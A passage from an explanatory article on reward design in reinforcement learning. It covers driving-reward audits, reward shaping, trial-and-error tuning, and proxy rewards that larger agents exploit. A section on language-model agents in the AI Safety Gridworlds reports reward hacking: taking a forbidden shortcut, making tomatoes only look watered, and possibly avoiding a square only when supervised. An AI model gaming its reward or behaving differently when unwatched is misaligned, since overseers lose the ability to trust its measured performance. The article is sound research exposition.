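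Under the CARLA reward, a completed route scores 1,003, so an agent that could always finish safely would still choose to. The wrong ranking matters when the car can't be sure of finishing, for example when a lorry hides the crossing traffic and the car must choose between going and waiting.

Ranking pairs of runs is one of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose.

| Check | Question for the designer | A failure is | Result for the driving papers |
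|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward include hints about how to behave, with no guarantee that they are harmless? | A fault | 13 of 19 clearly include hints |
| Order of preference | Does the reward rank two runs differently from people? | A fault | 7 of 9 prefer the crash |
| Risk tolerance | How high a chance of a crash does the reward accept? | A fault | All 9 accept too much |
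| Loopholes | Does the trained agent raise its score by doing something undesirable? | A fault | One racing car clings to the centre of the track |
| Missing goals | Does an outcome that matters have no term? | A warning | No count |
| Double counting | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | A warning | No count |
| Trial and error | Did the designer adjust the reward to make the agent learn better? | A warning | 8 of 8 teams that described their process |
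| Incomplete description | Is the reward, discount factor, step length or rule for ending a run missing? | A warning | 9 of 10 |

### How much risk a reward accepts

A real car rarely chooses between parking and a certain crash. More often, it has to decide whether some chance of a crash is acceptable. To find out how much risk a reward accepts, write G for the total reward of a run, and let p be the chance of success at which setting off and staying parked score the same on average:

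G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) ÷ (G(success) − G(crash))

The reward favours driving whenever the chance of success is higher than p. This is the indifference point, the same idea as the continuity axiom that a designer breaks by refusing any chance of a collision. To compare it with human driving, Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance. At the indifference point, the car completes p ÷ (1 − p) trips for every crash, and the crash itself comes after half a trip, so

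distance per collision = (p ÷ (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of one trip

One of the two rewards that ranked parking above crashing comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections, including some with blocked views. The reward subtracts 0.01 for every 0.2-second step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the far side. Knox and colleagues assume that crossing covers about 20 metres and takes 4 seconds. When the view is clear, each run is limited to 20 seconds.

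| Run | Steps | Time penalty | Outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20 | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Crash halfway | 10 | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Never moves | 100 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The indifference point is 9.1 ÷ 10.9, or 0.835. The reward therefore favours driving even if the car crashes on almost one attempt in six, or once every 0.11 km.

For intersections with a blocked view, the time limit is 60 seconds. The longer limit gives the car more time to wait and look, but it also raises the penalty for never moving from 1 point to 3. If crossing still takes 4 seconds, p falls to 0.65, so the reward favours driving even when the car crashes on more than one attempt in three. The collision penalty is the same in both versions, so the longer limit makes the car take greater risks where it sees less.

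Even the strictest of the nine rewards allows about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as Knox and colleagues estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. The comparison is rough. One of the rewards was for a racing video game, and the estimate for drunk teenagers multiplies police-reported crashes by a risk factor of 37. That estimate also covers every kind of road, while one reward covers only 20 especially dangerous metres at an intersection. These problems still seem unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

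The multiple of 2,000 implies that the drunk teenager has roughly one collision every 2,000 km. For the intersection reward to require even that level of safety, its collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10.

Such a penalty may stop the agent from learning. An untrained car crashes often, so it correctly learns that it isn't safe enough to drive, stops moving, and never gets the practice that would make it safer. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives tolerably well, or record the true penalty but train with a smaller one that rises to the true value as the car improves. They also point out that a penalty mild enough for a car that crashes on every third trip will be too mild once it crashes on every hundredth. Their answer is good in principle, but they leave testing the rising penalty to future research.

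### What a driving reward should count

To check for missing goals, a designer needs a list of goals to compare with the reward. For driving, Knox and colleagues suggest progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. An omitted goal has a weight of zero, which in some conditions lets an optimiser do unlimited harm, but adding a term for each goal is harder than it looks.

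Progress seems the simplest goal to reward, since the car could earn a hundredth of the total for each hundredth of the route. That reward would give the same average score to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, but most passengers would prefer the second. How bad it is to be left halfway also depends on things the car cannot observe, such as whether a passenger going to a pharmacy needs urgent medicine or a snack.

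Obedience to the law is hard to score because breaking it can lead to fines, hours in court and possibly time in prison, which have no obvious common unit. Passengers' experience is hard to measure even after the trip. A driver who brakes late may frighten passengers without putting them in danger. The designer could ask for ratings, but Knox and colleagues suggest that whether people use the service again may be better evidence.

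Terms can also overlap. If a self-driving car's reward has one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, it counts collision damage to the car twice. The designer can't just delete one of the terms, because the collision penalty also covers injuries to people and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear. The designer can instead split the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to other property and damage to the car, then drop the last part.

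Official safety figures cover even fewer goals, because each combines distance with a count of only one kind of event. California, for example, requires companies to report how far their self-driving cars travel between disengagements, which occur when the car stops driving itself or a safety driver takes over. A nervous safety driver who takes over more frequently makes this figure worse but may prevent collisions.

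Knox and colleagues propose expressing every goal in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. Governments already put a money value on preventing deaths. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60. Designers must still judge how much safety is worth, but that judgement is easier to inspect as a dollar amount than as a weight of −10.

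### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Many driving rewards include terms for behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. Adding these terms, which is called reward shaping, helps the agent learn but can discourage the right action. For example, a penalty for changing lanes makes a car less likely to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used reward shaping, and none of the eight explicitly separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether they were safe.

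Potential-based shaping can keep hints, like information bonuses, from changing the best policy. For hints, Φ can score each state, for example as the negative of its distance to the destination. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each step from state s to state s′ leaves the set of best policies unchanged. Discounted by γ per step, the extra rewards over n steps add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the run never ends and Φ stays within fixed limits, the first term shrinks to zero, so every policy receives the same total, −Φ(s₀).

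*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent can earn extra reward by going in circles under this scheme, although people sometimes say otherwise. Suppose Φ is −10 in every state and γ is 0.9. Each step then earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, so a car driving in circles gains a point at every step. Its discounted total is 10, the same as for every other policy.

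With the same numbers, if a designer forgot to set Φ to zero at the end of a run and left it at −10, a car that arrived after one step would collect 1 point and a car that wandered for a long time would collect nearly 10. The reward would therefore encourage wandering. With Φ at zero on arrival, the last step earns 10 points before discounting, and every car collects 10 in total however long it takes.

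The 1999 theorem also has a converse. A bonus that depends only on the transition and preserves the best policies in every environment must have this form, apart from a rescaling of the reward. Other bonuses may be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer has to show that separately.

The guarantee also holds when Φ is a function of beliefs because, as Heinonen and colleagues explain, the shaping adds the same amount to the value of every action available at a given belief. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on the history of states. The guarantee also holds when a simulator computes Φ from a state the agent never sees, because the total is still −Φ(s₀) and no policy can influence where a run starts. A simulator could therefore use the full state to guide the delivery cart's training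 without changing which policy is best for a cart behind a wall.

The guarantee doesn't cover how fast an agent learns, which *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes still depends on the choice of Φ. Attempts to extend the guarantee have failed. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method for converting any bonus into a potential. Other researchers showed in 2022 that the conversion could change the best policy. The 2022 group proposed shrinking the bonus to zero by the end of training, which resembles the rising collision penalty that Knox and colleagues suggest. With either method, the agent has to keep training under the true reward long enough to unlearn any bad habits it picked up earlier.

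### Tuning by trial and error

Eight author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had tuned a weighted sum by trial and error. Trial and error catches the worst loopholes, but it fits the reward to one learning algorithm, one length of training and one set of test roads. The designer then typically trains the final agent for longer than anyone has tested the reward.

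Knox and colleagues accept that a designer may adjust hints that are separate from the true reward, and may revise the true reward after realising that it misstated the goal. They object to changing the goal to make it easier for the agent to learn.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) measured how badly such tuning can overfit. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each run lasts 200 steps, and the true score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

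The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the true score the agents accumulated during training. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the rewards again. They measured agreement between the rankings on a scale where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Agreement was 0.07 when they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate. When they compared four algorithms on 107 rewards written by people, the highest agreement between any two was 0.25. One of those rewards led to an average true score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another.

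Some of this instability is expected, because a different discount factor can change which policy is best under a reward, and a score accumulated during training measures speed of learning as well as final behaviour. But a designer who tunes a reward by watching one agent learn can't tell these two effects apart.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to design a reward for the same game. The true score would have worked as the reward with every available algorithm, yet 97% of them added hints. The right policy was best under 83% of the final rewards when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but under only 47% when they were in opposite corners. A collision penalty tuned at a busy crossing could fail in the same way at a quiet one.

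Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and settled on one that was right at least in the easiest layout. Fifteen of them (68%) had tried and rejected a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms.

Most participants graded each situation by how good it seemed, without adding up the reward the agent would collect over time. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for being only thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, repeatedly collecting the 0.3, even though the order of the values looks reasonable.

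The study covers a single game, chosen because its true score is easy to write down, but many tasks have no such score. Booth and colleagues advise designers to define the reward twice, once to state the goal and once to help the agent learn. The first definition can then serve as the test.

### Failures that appear as agents improve

No list of runs worked out by hand will include everything an agent might try. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a learned reward with a low average error on recorded data can still produce a policy far from the best, mainly because training takes the agent into situations that the data rarely covered. The designer therefore has to test again after training, by comparing the agent's reward with a separate score of how well it did what the designer intended.

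Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) compared nine flawed proxy rewards with the true rewards across four simulated tasks in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000. With five of the proxies, more capable agents did worse on the true reward. In four of those cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size.

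In one task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true objective was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. This let the many cars already on the motorway go faster, which raised the average speed, but the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations. The smaller networks had shown no sign of this behaviour.

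Better observation, like a larger network, can make a flawed reward more harmful. In a simulated pandemic, an agent set the level of restrictions from test results without ever seeing the true number of infections, and its proxy reward ignored the political cost of restrictions. When the simulator tested more people, the agent's proxy score stayed about the same, but the true reward fell slightly. Evaluating the agent only with the old sensor would miss this drop.

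The proxy and the true reward usually rose and fell together, even in cases where training on the proxy did harm. A high correlation in ordinary runs is therefore only weak evidence that training on the proxy is safe.

One of the five failures depends on a debatable choice of true objective. Pan and colleagues trained an insulin-dosing agent on a proxy reward based on health risk, but scored it on the expected cost to a patient, at $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit. Larger networks prevented more dangerous episodes, but the extra insulin cost more than this saved. A patient who could afford the insulin might well prefer the larger network.

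The researchers also tried to detect bad policies automatically by measuring how far an agent's actions differed from those of a smaller agent that people had approved. On a scale where guessing scores 50%, one detector scored 89% on a traffic task but only 45% on the pandemic task, while another scored 88% on the pandemic task and 57% on a different traffic task. A designer who didn't already know what kind of failure to expect wouldn't know which detector to trust.

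### Language models in the gridworlds

These experiments used small networks trained from scratch on each task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) applied the same idea to language models, using the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles that DeepMind researchers published in 2017. Several of the puzzles have an observed reward, which an agent would receive in training, and a hidden score that measures what the designer wanted.

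In Absent Supervisor, a short route to the goal crosses a forbidden square. The observed reward penalises crossing it only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always penalises it. In Tomato Watering, the agent should water tomatoes, but it can also step on a bucket that makes every tomato look watered, much as the cleaning robot can close its eyes to avoid seeing a mess.

| Model | Absent Supervisor, observed | Absent Supervisor, hidden | Tomato Watering, observed | Tomato Watering, hidden |
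|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 | 0.4 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 | 12.3 | 7.8 | 3.8 |

In Tomato Watering, the only model whose observed and hidden scores were identical also had the highest hidden score. A designer who looked only at the observed reward would have ranked it last.

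In Absent Supervisor, the models took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there, so the gaps between their observed and hidden scores aren't evidence that they behave worse when nobody is watching. In the 2017 design, the penalty is 30 and the supervisor is present half the time, so an agent that always crosses the square will have a hidden score 15 points below its observed one. The gaps in the table are close to that, ranging from 13.5 to 17.1.

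The models also couldn't have known that the square was forbidden. To keep them from recognising the puzzles, Çağatan and Zhao gave them only the grid, their own symbol and the four possible moves. The prompts didn't mention a goal, a reward or a rule, so the untrained results are weak evidence that the models seek reward.

The researchers tested how much the missing instructions mattered in one puzzle, Boat Race. The agent should complete laps, but it can also collect reward by stepping on and off the same arrow. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, which closed a little over half of the gap with Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which scored 48 without being told.

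The evidence from training is stronger. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward in four puzzles, which did not include Tomato Watering. Before training, the models scored around −50 on both the observed and hidden rewards in Absent Supervisor. After training, two of three runs with the 7-billion model reached about 25 observed and 10 hidden, and the 14-billion model reached about 40 and 25. In these runs, training greatly raised the hidden score but also opened a gap between it and the observed score.

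The larger model may have a worse problem that its scores don't show, which is that it learned to avoid the forbidden square only under supervision. It would then escape the 30-point penalty in half its runs, raising both of its scores by about 15 and leaving the gap unchanged. This matches the difference between the two models. Separate scores for supervised and unsupervised runs would show whether this is what happened.

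In Boat Race, the trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models settled on the arrow trick, with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. The untrained Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps, with an observed reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. The trained models would have looked nearly as good as the untrained one to anyone monitoring only the observed reward.

The researchers tried giving credit to individual steps, prompting the agent to explore, showing it ten past steps instead of two, and rewarding randomness. None of these stopped the agent from taking the shortcut in Absent Supervisor. The models all date from 2025 or earlier and the puzzles are tiny, so we can't infer from the scores how often current models would take such shortcuts in real work.

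An agent can also get a good hidden score because it misunderstood its environment. Another puzzle tests whether an agent will avoid or disable a tile that may switch it off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41, close to the maximum, but its written reasoning showed that it had walked onto the tile because it mistook it for an item to collect. It behaved safely in that layout, but an agent with the same misunderstanding might behave differently if the tile looked like an obstacle.

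### Designers who assume full sight

All these tests use a modelled environment, which may let the agent observe more than it will in use. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, audited 66 papers published between 2018 and 2025 that applied reinforcement learning to computer security. Attackers hide what they do, so a program that defends a network rarely sees the network's full state.

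Twenty of the papers had clear problems with partial observability, meaning they treated the agent as if it saw everything and did nothing to compensate. Another 20 had lesser problems. Eight of these 40 papers acknowledged the issue but didn't address it. The other 26 papers either dealt with partial observability or studied a task where it didn't arise.

The audit included only papers that had appeared at a leading venue or attracted more than ten citations a year. Two reviewers judged every paper separately and agreed on 81.5% of their verdicts across all the pitfalls in the audit. They settled the rest by discussion, choosing the milder verdict when the evidence was unclear. The audit also found that 39 of the 66 papers left some part of the environment, the actions or the reward unclear, much as the driving papers did.

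McFadden and colleagues measured the effect on a program that searches websites for security holes. Its designers had used one number to represent several kinds of web-page element, so different attacks looked identical to the agent. Giving each kind its own number lengthened the state description from 47 numbers to 53. The share of holes found rose from 75.2% to 85.3%, averaged over 20 training runs. The uncertainty ranges overlap (59% to 91% before, 77% to 94% after), so the size of the benefit is unclear. An engineer who saw only the first result might have tried to fix the reward, although the problem was in how the state described the agent's attacks.

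### Varying the sensors and the weights together

Designers often test the weight and the sensor separately, holding one fixed while varying the other. This can miss a failure at the blind crossing. Suppose the designer expects a collision penalty C of 300 and a sensor that misses 10% of people. The table gives the average total penalty in seconds for a cart that looks first and creeps only after an alarm. Creeping straight across always has a total penalty of 10.

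| | Sensor misses 10% | Sensor misses 20% |
|---|---|---|
| C = 300 | 6.35 | 9.25 |
| C = 400 | 7.35 | 11.25 |

Raising C alone leaves looking first as the better policy, and so does worsening the sensor alone. Only when both change does creeping become better. A fuller test would go like this:

1. Write the true score separately from the reward. Let the simulator compute it from the full state, including injuries that the bumper would miss, and never train on it.
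2. Before training, score a few runs by hand: a safe crossing, a collision, waiting forever and looking forever. Work out what chance of a collision the reward accepts.
3. Pick a low, an expected and a high value for each weight and each sensor error, and train on every combination. Three values of C and three miss rates make nine combinations. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs for any result, and preferably 20 or more.
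4. Run each trained agent with sensor errors it didn't meet in training, including errors that repeat, such as a parked van that blocks every look.
5. Report the reward and the true score side by side, and separately for visible and hidden people and for monitored and unmonitored trips. Watch the runs where the two scores disagree, and some where both are good, to see why the agent succeeded.
6. Count enough runs. If a cart makes n independent crossings without a collision, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 crossings without a collision, for each combination.
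7. Repeat the test after any change to the network, the length of training or the sensor, even if the change is an improvement.
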